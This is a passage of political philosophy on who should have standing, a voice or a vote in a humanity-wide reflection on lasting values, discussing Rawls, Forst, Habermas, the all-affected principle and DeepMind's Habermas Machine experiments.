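Rawls describes one kind of decent people in detail and invents a Muslim country, Kazanistan, as an example. He calls its political system a *decent consultation hierarchy*. The American political theorist Stephen Macedo (2004), in *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another*, defends Rawls and explains how such a system works. People take part in public life primarily as members of groups, and the rulers must consult representatives of every group before they use their power. Members may dissent, and officials must respond to the substance of what they say. An official cannot refuse to listen because he thinks the dissenters are too ignorant to understand. If his answer does not satisfy them, they may protest again, as long as they explain why, and he must give them a fuller answer. If a society has long oppressed a group, such as women, most members of the body representing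 that group must be people who suffered the oppression.

Suppose the rulers of Kazanistan want to turn a market into a parade ground. The traders object that they will lose their living, and the rulers reply that the army needs the space. The traders then propose a different site. The rulers must explain what is wrong with that site, but they can go ahead if their answer is sincere and refers to the common good. The traders have standing to object through their group, but they cannot vote on the decision.

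Islam is privileged in Kazanistan, and only Muslims may hold the higher political offices. Non-Muslims can practise their religions without fear, however, and can rise to high command in the armed forces. Anyone may emigrate, with the society's help if necessary. Rawls does not claim that Kazanistan is fully just. Tasioulas (2002), in *From Utopia to Kazanistan*, criticises him for regarding it as the best that people can realistically hope for, and argues that nobody has to accept this pessimistic conclusion.

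### Why Rawls rejects a single meeting of all persons

The philosophers Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge drew on Rawls's earlier work to propose a single original position for all human beings. The representatives would not know which country they came from, so they would presumably choose equal liberties for everyone, as they do when the original position covers one liberal society. Rawls rejected this proposal, and *Peace or Justice?* (Audard, 2006) collects his reasons.

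Rawls thought such a meeting would settle too much in advance. If everyone enters it with the equal rights of a citizen in a constitutional democracy, we have ruled out Kazanistan before examining it, and liberal governments ought to work to make every society liberal. He replied that we cannot know that every non-liberal society is unacceptable until we have tried to work out reasonable terms between peoples.

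Rawls also worried that liberal peoples would deny decent peoples the respect they deserve by refusing to treat them as equals, since members of a people are attached to their culture and proud of their history. He expected respect to achieve more than pressure, because a decent people that is respected may come to see the advantages of liberal institutions for itself. He even opposed subsidies that reward other countries for becoming more liberal. He wanted liberal peoples to tolerate decent ones as liberal citizens tolerate fellow citizens whose religion they think mistaken.

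Rawls saw no contradiction in rulers demanding abroad the equality that they refuse at home. Similarly, a town may consult two churches as equals even though a bishop governs one and the congregation governs the other by vote. But the comparison has a weakness. The bishop's parishioners can vote as citizens of the town and are free to join the other church, whereas a dissenter in Kazanistan has no second membership to fall back on. She may emigrate, but only if another country will admit her, because Rawls also holds that people need another people's consent before they move into its territory.

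Critics also attack Rawls from the opposite direction. Audard points out that Rawls's hope that decent peoples will become liberal reminds some readers of colonial officials, who ranked societies by how civilised they thought them. Rawls can answer that a decent people keeps its equal place even if it never reforms. But liberal peoples would still respect it while quietly waiting for it to change, which its members may find insulting.

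Macedo defends Rawls's conclusion but thinks diversity is the wrong basis for it. If disagreement were enough to weaken the principles of justice, the content of justice would depend on how much people happened to disagree. He starts instead from the value of collective self-government. Members of a political community tax, police and sometimes conscript each other, and they share responsibility for the results. Outsiders should therefore respect their decisions, including their mistakes. He adds the condition that the people, "all of them", must be ruling themselves. A regime loses its claim to full respect if some groups cannot express their interests in the political process.

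### Forst's three objections

In chapter 10 of *The Right to Justification*, Forst argues that Rawls's theory has a moral deficit, a democratic deficit and a deficit of equality.

The moral deficit has two sides. First, Rawls claims to argue only from a liberal point of view, but his human rights bind everyone, including outlaw states. Forst therefore thinks Rawls must be relying on a respect for all persons that he does not openly defend. Second, Rawls leaves rights off the list so that decent peoples can agree to it, but Forst denies that the missing rights are specifically liberal. A serf who demands his freedom and a woman who demands equal treatment are responding to injustice, and neither needs to know any liberal philosophy to do so. Forst also finds it paternalistic for outsiders to decide which rights people have when those people could settle it by giving each other reasons.

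Rawls can fairly reply that his list of human rights ought to be short if its purpose is to set out when outsiders may use sanctions or force. Forst himself would reserve intervention for systematic violations of basic rights. But people can owe each other much more than respect for those rights. Whether the council should admit women depends on what the members of that society owe each other, and a list of grounds for outside intervention doesn't help answer that.

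Forst's democratic objection starts from Rawls's own reasons for tolerating decent regimes:

1. Liberal peoples should tolerate a decent regime because it expresses the self-determination of its members.
2. It does this only if the members accept it without coercion.
3. Its legitimacy therefore rests on their acceptance, which explains why Rawls makes its officials answer dissenters.
4. When some members challenge the existing order and ask for an equal say, they no longer accept it.
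5. The rulers can then refuse them only by letting the majority's acceptance count for everyone, which means giving up the second premise.
6. A decent regime therefore has no good reason to refuse its members a say once they ask for one.

This resembles Forst's argument about cultural integrity, but here he takes the crucial premise from Rawls's account of a decent people.

A Rawlsian could deny that a regime needs everybody's acceptance. A republic can be legitimate even though some of its citizens are monarchists, and perhaps a decent regime needs only broad support and a serious procedure for hearing dissent. But the republic gives the monarchist the same vote as everyone else, so he loses on equal terms. Kazanistan denies the dissenter equal terms and then counts other people's support against her. Forst's argument succeeds against that, but it applies only where somebody asks for a justification,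 so if every member of Kazanistan is content with the consultation hierarchy, Forst has little to object to in practice.

The deficit of equality concerns wealth and power. Representatives of citizens start from an equal division of basic goods such as income and opportunity, but representatives of peoples start only from equal respect for each people's independence and do not consider any principle for sharing wealth. Rawls adds a duty to assist burdened societies, which ends once they can govern themselves. Forst leaves aside why all individuals do not meet, and argues that even representatives of peoples might want more than this. Rawls attributes poverty mainly to bad local institutions, but Forst thinks that powerful outsiders exploit many poor countries and that local elites profit from it. In his view, people lack above all an equal opportunity to shape the global rules under which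 they live.

Macedo answers that peoples have different priorities. The French may have lower incomes than the Americans because they have chosen more leisure and social services, and nobody owes them compensation for that. But he accepts that colonial rule and unfair trade create further obligations, which Rawls's theory leaves out because it describes an ideal world. This concession covers much of Forst's complaint. In the actual world, giving every people an equal seat would not make them equal, since a delegate whose government depends on another country's loans may hesitate to vote against that country.

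### Is there a human right to democracy?

Benhabib (2011) doubts that peoples are suitable units. In *Is There a Human Right to Democracy?*, she accuses Rawls and his followers of "methodological holism", meaning that they treat a people or a worldview as more coherent than it is. Ninety-nine per cent of Turks are Muslims, but a philosopher who represented Turkey by this fact would miss an argument about Islam and modernity that goes back to the Ottoman Empire. Malaysians who oppose religious orthodoxy can draw on Buddhist, Confucian and secular liberal thought from their own history. She thinks that philosophers who overlook such debates are being ignorant, even if they call it tolerance. She wants Buddhists and Catholics to talk to each other, rather than have a philosopher imagine what they could agree on, as Rawls does.

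The charge is only partly fair to Rawls. His peoples are political communities, not religions, and he expects dissent within them. But this dissent is not represented at the international meeting, where each people's representative defends one position. Another criticism, from Audard, illustrates the danger of imagining other people's views. She thinks Rawls made Kazanistan hierarchical and communal but overlooked the bargaining that, she says, people in many non-liberal cultures use to reach agreement.

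Benhabib's title repeats that of an earlier essay by the American philosopher Joshua Cohen, *Is there a Human Right to Democracy?* Cohen answers no, although he believes that justice requires democracy. He regards human rights as the most urgent part of justice, the part that every political society owes to everyone in it. A society can therefore respect all human rights and still be unjust. He also thinks that believers may have to develop their tradition further before they can accept human rights, so he does not reduce these rights to what existing traditions have in common.

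Cohen thinks human rights plausibly include a right to collective self-determination, which requires less than democracy does. The political process must represent the different interests and opinions of those who have to obey the law and be accountable to them. Everyone must be able to dissent from decisions and appeal them. The government must explain its decisions publicly in terms of the good of the whole society. A country where only followers of the official religion can hold office might still meet all these conditions.

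Benhabib calls Cohen's position self-contradictory. He wants a society to give due consideration to each member's good and to protect dissent, but she does not see how it could do so without independent representative institutions. She also points out that he never describes such a society, whereas Rawls at least described Kazanistan. She accepts that different countries may interpret the same right differently, but only if the people who live under an interpretation helped to make it. Otherwise outsiders would have to accept whatever a regime said its members' rights were.

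Cohen's position is more stable than Benhabib suggests, because he does require representation, though not political equality. Britain in 1900 had a parliament, independent courts and a lively press, and women could petition and protest although they could not vote in parliamentary elections. So a society can combine protected dissent with unequal political rights. But British women petitioned for the vote for about fifty years before Parliament gave it to any of them, which supports Benhabib's suspicion that rulers need not take dissent seriously when the dissenters cannot vote them out.

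In practice the two philosophers are fairly close. Benhabib describes the right to democracy as an aspiration and denies that it could justify changing another country's regime by force. Cohen agrees that an undemocratic society is unjust. They differ about what outsiders may say to it. On the Rawlsian view that Cohen sets out, a decent society meets the standards to which peoples may hold each other, so they have no grounds to reproach it, while Benhabib wants activists and organisations from many countries to keep criticising it. Peter (2015), in *A Human Right to Democracy?*, reports that many philosophers reject the right to democracy because they think it conflicts with a people's right to choose its own constitution. The two rights would conflict if a people freely chose an undemocratic constitution, but outsiders cannot know that it did so from the word of a government that its people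 had no part in choosing.

### From foreign policy to common values

Rawls's defenders can answer many of these criticisms by pointing to the purpose of his theory. He distinguished how peoples treat each other from how they treat their own members, so liberal peoples can respect Kazanistan without approving of it. Audard thinks he never made clear whether he was aiming at justice or peace, and that his theory would have been easier to defend if he had claimed only to secure peace. Limiting the theory to peace would be a good defence, but it would make the theory less relevant to a long reflection. Participants in a reflection have to examine each other's values together, which people can avoid doing if they only want to keep the peace.

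Rawls's defenders also insist that consultation is a real form of voice. They are right, and in one respect it may be better than what many democracies provide, since voters there seldom get a reasoned reply from a minister. Macedo adds that women in traditional societies often want gradual change without giving up their membership, and may not welcome pressure from abroad. He may well be right, but a woman who does not want foreign pressure on her government may still want to speak for herself in a discussion of humanity's future, and listening to her would not coerce her society.

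Their appeal to self-determination is harder to apply to a norm for the whole world. A people's claim to make its own mistakes is most convincing when its own members bear the consequences. If the council helps decide a global norm, it also governs people in Peru and Norway, who never accepted its authority. Self-determination would give a people a reason to stay outside a common norm, but it does not show that only its rulers should speak for its members when others are making one.

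Macedo's own reasoning favours including persons in some cases. He thinks that fellow citizens owe each other so much because they govern each other, and that worldwide distributive justice makes no sense without a worldwide political community. If a reflection ended in norms that a global authority enforced directly on every person, people would be governing each other across borders in that matter, and Macedo would have less reason to consider only what peoples owe each other. If peoples instead signed a treaty and each carried it out through its own laws, his reason would still largely apply.

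Rawls's patience with decent peoples also depends on their having time to reform. He can leave reform to their members because a people that excludes women from office today may admit them in fifty years, and the women can then change its policies. But they could not undo an irreversible decision made before they were admitted. If the reflection lasts for centuries and people put off irreversible choices until the end, as Ord proposes, Rawls's patience is much more reasonable than if delegates had to decide everything within a few years.

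Rawls's representatives are also imaginary. He describes them as rational and devoted to the fundamental interests of those they represent, so they cannot be corrupt, vain or afraid of losing office. Actual governments have interests of their own. Even if imagining representatives of peoples is the right way to find fair principles, it does not follow that real rulers should represent their peoples in a real discussion.

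Rawls also reserves membership for well-ordered peoples. Outlaw states, burdened societies and benevolent absolutisms take no part in agreeing on the principles, so a reflection that followed Rawls would leave out everyone who lives in them. Many people under the worst governments have had no say in how they are ruled, and excluding them from the reflection because of their rulers would wrong them further, even if a foreign policy can reasonably distinguish between governments that keep their word and those that do not.

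Rawls's concern about respect does carry over. If foreign organisers invited individuals and ignored their society's institutions, many members of that society might regard the result as a foreign imposition, including some who dislike those institutions. This is a good reason to hear peoples as collective bodies, but it doesn't justify excluding individuals, and some designs give seats to both persons and states.

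The society in the test case would not yet qualify as decent. The labourer belongs to no recognised association, so nobody represents him, and the council would have to ensure that he was represented before other peoples owed the society full respect. The council would also have to answer the substance of the woman's petition, and answer her again if she explained why she was still dissatisfied. Suppose it does all this, and the labourer's new association tells him about the proposed norm and passes on his opinion. After hearing everyone and giving its reasons, the council sends the jurist abroad to support the ban on redesigning human nature.

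The jurist may find that other peoples do not want a worldwide norm of either kind. On Rawls's principles, peoples are independent and parties to the agreements that bind them, so they could hardly impose a norm on societies that took no part in making it, unless it protected one of the few human rights on Rawls's list. A treaty between willing peoples is more likely, and every other people would decide for itself. The jurist could then keep redesign out of his own country but could not prevent it elsewhere. The woman would live under the council's ban, which would cover the changes that might make childbirth safer. She could petition again, or ask her society to help her emigrate if a country that permitted those changes would let her in.

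## Who is affected, and what a seat would consist of

Under Rawls's principles, the woman's say in the ban depends on how her own council consults her. Two principles from democratic theory would give her a say because of what the decision does to her, whichever people she belongs to. The *all-affected principle* gives everyone affected by a decision a right to take part in making it. The *all-subjected principle* gives that right to everyone who must obey the result.

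The all-affected principle goes back to the Roman law maxim that all must approve what touches all. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren 2017) explains its appeal by the basic democratic intuition that I should want a say in decisions that significantly affect my life. The all-subjected principle is more closely tied to how modern states extended the vote. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz 2015) finds it in Olympe de Gouges's declaration during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature.

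The two principles often pick out different people. If a country dams a river, farmers across the border may lose their water even though they aren't subject to that country's laws. Conversely, Lagerspetz remarks that many Finnish laws bind him even though, as an academic with little property, he could neither obey nor disobey them.

### Goodin's argument for including nearly everyone

In 2007 the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that the all-affected principle, taken strictly, would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly every decision. As Lagerspetz reconstructs it, the argument starts from the fact that who is affected can depend on how the vote turns out. Suppose the town can afford either to repair its bridge or to dredge its harbour. Repairs would affect only the farmer, and dredging would affect only the fishermen. If only people actually affected by the decision may vote, the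 town cannot know who they are until the vote is over. It makes more sense to include everyone whom either choice would affect.

But the town could also have given the money to a hospital abroad, so the patients there had an interest in the town's decision. Somebody also chose which two projects would reach the ballot, and the people who would have gained from other projects had an interest in that choice. Goodin concludes that, ideally, almost every person on earth would have a vote on "virtually everything virtually everywhere". He admits that this is impractical and suggests looking for the feasible arrangement that comes closest.

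Lagerspetz thinks this is the only coherent reading of the principle, but that it makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries between electorates, which is what people wanted it for. The principle does not even show which arrangement comes closest to satisfying it. If humanity cannot vote on the bridge, a vote by the next largest group, say the whole country, may be no better, since whatever made a world vote impractical or wrong may count against a national one too. Similarly, if all persons cannot decide on common values together, it does not follow that whole peoples should decide instead.

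Goodin sees little danger in including too many people, because he argues that voters with nothing at stake would choose at random and cancel each other out, leaving the decision to those who care. Lagerspetz imagines a thousand affected people among a million unaffected ones, and answers that real people also vote from prejudice or because they dislike how others live. Even if the million did vote at random, their votes would seldom split evenly, and the gap between the two sides would often be close to a thousand. The affected people, all voting the same way, would lose about one time in six.

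A narrower version of the principle might avoid some of this. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask which interests should count, and whether a decision must actually affect them or whether a probable or merely possible effect is enough. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* confines the principle to people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination. That limit would exclude most of the world's people from decisions about the town's budget, but hardly anyone from a decision on whether people may redesign human nature.

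### Fraser's case for subjection

The American philosopher Nancy Fraser, in *Abnormal Justice*, prefers the all-subjected principle. She examines disputes in which people disagree about who counts as well as what is fair. When unions in rich countries try to block imports made under poor safety standards, workers' organisations in poor countries call this unjust protectionism. Both claim to want justice for workers, but they have different workers in mind. Fraser calls it *misframing* when a political boundary wrongly shuts people out of a dispute about justice. A poor woman may be a full citizen of a weak state and still have no way to challenge the foreign creditors and investors who have power over it.

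Fraser thinks citizenship is a bad test of who counts, because privileged nations can use it to shield themselves from criticism. Common humanity is a more generous test, but it includes everyone in everything, regardless of how people are actually related. The all-affected principle is based on those relations, but Fraser objects that it would also include everyone, since everything eventually affects everyone through the butterfly effect. It also leaves the choice of who counts to social scientists who trace causes.

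Her test is whether people are subject to the same *governance structure*, a body that sets enforceable ground rules for their dealings with each other. She counts the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund as such structures, as well as states. Africans shut out of the global economy still count, because its rules shut them out. Everyone lives under several such structures, local and global, so the people entitled to take part differ from one matter to another.

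Subjection also extends to people outside a state's borders, as Goodin points out in his chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray 2024). States have traditionally claimed the right to prosecute anyone who forges their currency, wherever the forger lives. A baker in Peru would therefore have a claim to vote on Japan's counterfeiting law. Fraser could accept this because she wants a separate frame for each matter, and the baker would gain no say over Japanese schools.

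### Deciding on lasting values

If a reflection ended in a norm that somebody enforced everywhere, everyone would be affected by the norm and subject to it. Goodin's conclusion would then no longer seem absurd, and Fraser's objection to a single worldwide frame would no longer apply, because the matter would be worldwide.

The two principles can give different answers if nobody enforces a common norm. Suppose one rich country permits heritable changes, and a century later its altered citizens have taken the best work everywhere. The country never gave foreigners orders, so under the all-subjected principle they had no claim to be heard, although the decision changed their children's lives. Settlers who took over other star systems might likewise use up opportunities open to everyone without ruling anyone. The all-affected principle therefore seems better for deciding whom people owe reasons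 for a lasting choice, and the all-subjected principle for deciding who should share in making an enforced rule.

Goodin says that the two principles determine only who should vote on matters that people ought to settle by voting. He leaves the choice of those matters to other principles, including limited government, which keeps public decisions out of private life. For example, a man's religious conversion may distress his neighbors, but their distress does not entitle them to vote on it.

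### Those who cannot speak for themselves

Lagerspetz restricts the all-affected principle to competent adults to set aside disputes about everyone else. A long reflection cannot do this, because most of the people it might affect do not exist yet. Lagerspetz accepts that someone could represent their interests and that this might lead to better decisions. But he denies that it would be participation, because people who do not exist cannot authorise a representative. On his view, Ord's ombudspersons would protect future people without giving them a part in the decision.

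In *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman 2022), the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius works out what would happen if future people had perfect proxies, whom he calls guardian angels. Each angel votes for the outcome that is best for the person she represents, and her vote is weighted by how much that person stands to gain or lose. Living people who cannot use a vote also have angels, while other living people vote in their own interest, with their votes weighted in the same way.

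If w(A) and w(B) are a person's welfare in two outcomes, her vote has the weight |w(A) − w(B)| and goes to whichever outcome is better for her. If she would exist in only one outcome, her vote has the weight of her welfare there. The outcome with the larger total welfare always wins, as total utilitarians recommend. Suppose humanity must choose between a future with one billion people at a welfare of 100 each and one with 200 billion people at a welfare of 1 each. The angels of the larger population win by 200 billion to 100 billion, although the lives they vote for are barely worth living. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

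Arrhenius gets this result by assuming that existing can be better for a person than never existing. If that assumption is false, people who would live in only one of the two futures have nothing at stake, so their angels are indifferent and the choice belongs to the living and to those who will be born either way. Humanity therefore could not give future people weighted votes without first settling this very hard ethical question, which a long reflection would presumably need to discuss. That is a good reason to begin by giving their advocates a voice but no vote.

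Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, holds that we cannot affect people who live several generations after us, so the all affected principle does not require us to include them. A familiar argument for such a view is that different policies lead to different people being born, so no distant descendant can complain that a policy left her worse off than she would otherwise have been. But a woman born into slavery under a law made three centuries earlier can object that nobody could justify the law to her, even if she owes her existence to it. Her objection does not require comparing her life with any other.

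Small children also have standing before they can speak for themselves, but they can soon correct the people who speak for them. In a reflection that lasted centuries, an infant would need an advocate for a few years and could then take part for decades, as long as nobody had made an irreversible decision in the meantime. Arrhenius cites a rule from Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that people should represent themselves whenever possible, and otherwise have the trustee most likely to take correct account of their interests. A parent will usually be the right trustee for a baby, but not for a fifteen-year-old daughter who has her own opinions.

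Some adults will never be able to argue, because of a profound intellectual disability or advanced dementia. Forst holds that they keep their right to justification. A nurse who looks after such a man every day can report that crowds frighten him and music calms him, which is evidence about the arrangements he could live with. She has no evidence of what he thinks about the divine origin of the human form, so if she claimed to express his opinion on that, she would be repeating her own.

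Animals fit these theories less well. Human decisions affect them, and they can suffer, which according to Fraser is one of the features philosophers use to decide who counts. But (D) concerns what people could agree to in discourse, and a hen could not agree to anything. People may owe it to hens not to hurt them, and owe each other an account of how they treat hens, without owing hens a justification. An advocate could still testify to what hens seek and avoid. Denying hens a justification because they cannot take part in discourse creates a difficulty about the man with the disability, who will never join a discourse either. Forst includes him because he is a human being, but a defender of animals will ask why belonging to the species should matter so much.

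In the volume that Bowman edited, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg find that neither principle excludes a mind from an electorate merely because it is artificial. To qualify, a mind would need *agency*, roughly the ability to take part in decisions, and *patiency*, which means that how others treat it matters for its own sake. They think it uncertain whether any artificial mind will ever have both. A program might argue brilliantly even though nothing could go well or badly for it. People could then learn from its arguments without owing it a justification. Even if a mind did qualify, giving every mind an equal vote would be a problem if its owner could make a million copies of it.

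### A minute for each person

If everyone alive addressed humanity for one minute each, one after another and without breaks, all 8.2 billion people would need about 15,600 years. Only about 526,000 people could speak in a year, while about 130 million would be born, so nearly everyone would die before their turn. MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for ten thousand years. If they spoke one at a time, each would have about half a minute.

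If all of humanity met at the same time in groups of ten, each person could speak for six minutes in an hour but would hear only nine others. To hear one minute from everybody, a listener would need 15,600 years, or roughly two hundred lifetimes. An equal voice therefore cannot mean that everyone hears everyone. Somebody, perhaps with the help of machines, has to select or condense what people say, and whoever does this gains power over the result.

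### Citizens, outlooks and lots

In essays from the 2000s, Habermas proposed a reformed United Nations whose General Assembly would represent both the world's citizens and its states. The organisation's only tasks would be to keep the peace and protect human rights. Large regional powers, modelled on the European Union, would negotiate on matters such as energy and the environment. Under this plan, the jurist could speak for his state while the woman stood for election as a representative of its citizens. But somebody would have to ensure that the council allowed a free election. Even in a chamber with a thousand citizens' seats, each member would represent 8.2 million people, many of whom would disagree with their representative.

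Habermas also relied on argument outside such chambers, where people can take part without holding a seat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a public debate could cross borders, at least for a while, as the debates about the wars in Vietnam and Iraq did.

Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, reminds critics who call a popularly elected United Nations chamber wildly unrealistic that equal votes also came late within states. Rulers first had to accept limits on arbitrary power and answer to a small group, which almost always grew afterwards. If world institutions develop in the same way, people may get a right to answers long before they get a vote. This history is encouraging, but those outside the group may have to wait for generations, which would be too late for an irreversible decision.

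In *Discursive Representation* (2008), the political theorist John Dryzek and his co-author Simon Niemeyer suggested representing discourses instead of persons. They mean shared ways of understanding some part of the world, called outlooks here because Habermas uses "discourse" for a kind of argument. Researchers could ask people to rank statements about redesigning human nature, group similar rankings, and invite someone typical of each group. There are far fewer outlooks than people, so a fairly small chamber could include all the main ones. A rare outlook would get the same hearing as a popular one, which helps in a search for good arguments but would be unfair in a vote.

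The woman might do well under this scheme, because her combination of religious faith and belief in equality could count as an outlook of its own, and she would not need the council to nominate her. The labourer may have no opinion yet, so there might be nothing of his to represent. The researchers would also have to write the statements, and like the colonial officials who asked scholars to define Hinduism, they might help create the positions they meant to discover.

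A lottery can include people who have no office, association or opinion. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly used one to bring together a hundred people to discuss the climate and ecological crisis. They first drew a hundred places on the map, giving populous areas a higher chance. Local organisations then recruited candidates near each place, and a second draw produced a group that roughly resembled humanity in traits such as sex, age and education. The members met online for nearly seventy hours between October and December. They presented their first conclusions at the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow and later published a *People's Declaration*, to which no government had to reply. It called for a human right to a healthy environment and for laws against ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature.

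The assembly showed that strangers from all over the world can deliberate and agree on a text, but not that the rest of humanity would have agreed or that governments will listen. With a hundred seats, a given person has about one chance in 82 million of being drawn, so although the lottery gives everyone an equal chance of a voice, almost no one gets one. If the society in the test case had eight million people, the chance that any of them would be drawn is about one in ten. But the labourer would have the same chance as the jurist, and recruiters who reached his district would have to tell him about the question.

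### Why standing does not imply a vote

A person's standing limits what others may decide about her, while a vote gives her a share of the power to decide, and she can have one without the other. Fereshta Ludin could vote in Germany, but the majority in her state still banned her headscarf without giving her reasons she could share. An infant has standing but no vote. Lagerspetz makes a similar point about Habermas's discourse principle (D), which gives nobody an actual right to assent or dissent. The real discussions that Habermas called for would add only a chance to speak.

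Standing can also protect a person where a vote would not. One ballot in a referendum of all humanity would almost never change the result, but one good objection can show that a norm is unjustified even if everyone else voted for it.

Getting from standing to a vote requires a further argument. Suppose several drafts survive every valid objection and people must still choose between them. Anyone who claims more power over that choice than the others must justify this to them, and they need not accept his own opinion that he is wiser. Equal power is therefore the natural starting point. But this argument applies only where somebody will enforce the decision, and only among those who must obey it. Even then, a fair lottery for seats might distribute power as equally as a ballot.

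The all-affected principle does not directly imply equal votes either, because decisions affect people unequally. Axel Gosseries, another contributor to the volume that Bowman edited, considers giving old people votes that count for less, on the grounds that they will live with the results for less time. He finds serious objections, including that such a vote may suggest its holder is worth less. That is a good objection, but it rests on people's equal status, which one cannot establish by measuring how a decision affects them.

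Applied to a worldwide norm, the four theories give each person the following:

| | Standing | Voice | Qualified veto | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas | Yes, if the norm affects her | Yes, in real discourse where possible, otherwise through an advocate | Not by that name, though a sound objection shows that the norm is invalid | Not from (D); his world assembly would let her elect a representative |
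| Forst | Yes, even if she cannot argue | Yes, she may demand reasons and contest them | Yes, if her objection is reciprocal and general | A part in shaping the norm if an authority imposes it on her, in a form that those subject to it must settle |
| Benhabib | Yes | Yes, with equal rights to raise topics and question the rules | No, because she does not expect universal agreement | Only as a citizen of a democracy, though people may argue about who should be a citizen |
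| Rawls | To basic human rights; otherwise as a member of her people | At home only, and in a decent people through her group | No | None between peoples; at home if her people is liberal |

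## What a humanity-wide reflection could decide, and whether AI could give everyone a voice

Ord and MacAskill want a long reflection to find out which future would be best, but Habermas and Forst developed their theories to test norms that bind everyone. A person could therefore have standing, a voice and even a vote in a discussion that cannot determine which future would be best.

### Which questions people could settle together

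Much of Ord's agenda is moral in Habermas's sense. If one settlement on a distant planet wants to test a weapon that might destroy the others, they can object without appealing to any view of the good life. Later settlers can do the same if the first arrivals claim the whole planet and leave them nothing.

Once the settlers have fair shares, whether to use them for prayer, research or family life is an ethical choice, and it is theirs to make. Humanity probably has too few common values to agree on one answer, but people can still learn from each other. A man who has worked all his life might change his plans after hearing a monk describe his day, but this would not show that everybody should live in a monastery.

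An ethical question becomes partly moral when one group's answer would prevent others from living by theirs. If monks want a valley silent and miners want to dig there, (D) can help them find fair terms for sharing it, but it can't settle whether silence is better than mining. MacAskill's scheme of equal shares would apply the same idea to the whole universe, letting people avoid the ethical question wherever they can divide what they disagree about.

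Many supporters of a long reflection would find this too modest. If one kind of future would be far better than a universe divided by a fair treaty, they would regard settling for the treaty as a terrible moral mistake. Habermas could not call it a moral mistake as long as the treaty wronged nobody. A total utilitarian would also count it as a moral loss if humanity stayed at ten billion people when it could support a trillion happy ones, but under (D), nobody can complain of never having been born. The two sides disagree about what morality is, and participants who adopted Habermas's whole theory at the start would settle that question before discussing it. They could instead use (D) only to decide what they may impose on each other, and keep arguing about what would be best.

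### Habermas on redesigning human nature

Redesigning human nature is harder to classify. In *The Future of Human Nature* (German original 2001), Habermas worried about parents who choose their children's genes. If a couple sent their daughter to piano lessons, she could argue with them, refuse to practise and later make up her own mind about their plans. Habermas thinks she could not answer them in this way if they had given her genes for musical talent, because they would have made the choice before she was born and she could not undo it. She might then find it hard to see herself as the sole author of her life. Children normally grow up to be their parents' equals, but she and her parents could never swap the roles of designer and designed.

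Habermas makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because doctors can presume that the future patient would consent. He does not extend the exception to enhancements. He says that even a better memory, which parents may believe would be good for anyone, is not always a blessing.

Genetic changes and upbringing differ less than his argument requires. A girl whose parents start her on the violin at three cannot undo that either, and genes for musical talent do not force her to play. The argument is more convincing for a genetic change that made her unusually obedient, since she would then be less able to object to it.

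This part of Habermas's case is moral because it concerns how one generation may treat another. It supports the jurist's objection to irreversible changes. But the exception for disease might cover much of what the woman wants, if safer childbirth counts as preventing serious harm.

Habermas also makes an argument he considers ethical. He thinks people can treat each other as free and equal partly because they see themselves as beings nobody designed. If they stopped seeing themselves that way, they might no longer feel bound by morality. He places the question of what kind of beings we want to be in the ethics of the species, so the "we" is all of humanity. That is a good reason to discuss the question together, but it does not give people a common answer. The jurist may think a designed being would lack something sacred, while someone else may regard self-improvement as the most human of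 activities. Unless one persuades the other, a common norm would have to rest on the moral argument alone.

### The Habermas Machine

Even if people kept to moral questions, nobody could listen to everyone alive for even a minute each. AI might help, because it can process far more text than a person can read. People could use it to translate and summarize what participants say, draft statements they might all accept, or simulate what absent people would say.

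The best-known experiment concerns drafting. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a system that they built at Google DeepMind and named the Habermas Machine. It consists of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and works as follows:

1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
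2. One model drafts many possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts from each person's opinion how she would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election.
4. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves and write private criticisms of the winner.
5. The system produces revised statements, which the participants rank again.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators were not professionals, but they received some training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's by a modest margin, 56 per cent to 44. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more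 strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no more likely to include the minority's view.

Groups also became less divided as members moved closer to a common position. The gap between the shares of members on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average. This did not happen in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, but those members never talked to each other, so the result does not show that the machine works better than a conversation. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from private mediation, whether by a human or a machine.

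On average, minorities made up 29 per cent of a divided group. The first statements gave minority opinions about that much weight, and the revised statements gave them 36 per cent. The participants themselves moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, who met for three one-hour sessions in 2023. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The researchers see no reason why their findings should hold only in Britain. But the participants already shared a parliament and a language, and the jurist may share much less with the citizens of a secular country.

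According to the writer Alex Ross, quoted in Simanaitis (2026), Google used Habermas's name for the tribute without his permission, and the news apparently horrified him.

### Agreement and deliberation

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, the philosopher Alessandro Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but he questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and how morally inclusive it is. (D) gives a reason for such doubts. People enter discourse to find out whether a norm deserves their agreement, whereas the Habermas Machine searches for the wording they are most likely to endorse. It might propose that humanity should alter human nature only in ways that respect human dignity. The jurist could endorse this because he thinks it excludes nearly every change, and the woman because she thinks it allows safer childbirth, so they would agree on the wording without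 agreeing on a norm.

Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement and still hold different views afterwards. Such a statement can be useful, since people often misunderstand what they disagree about. But high endorsement of such a statement is not evidence that people have accepted a norm.

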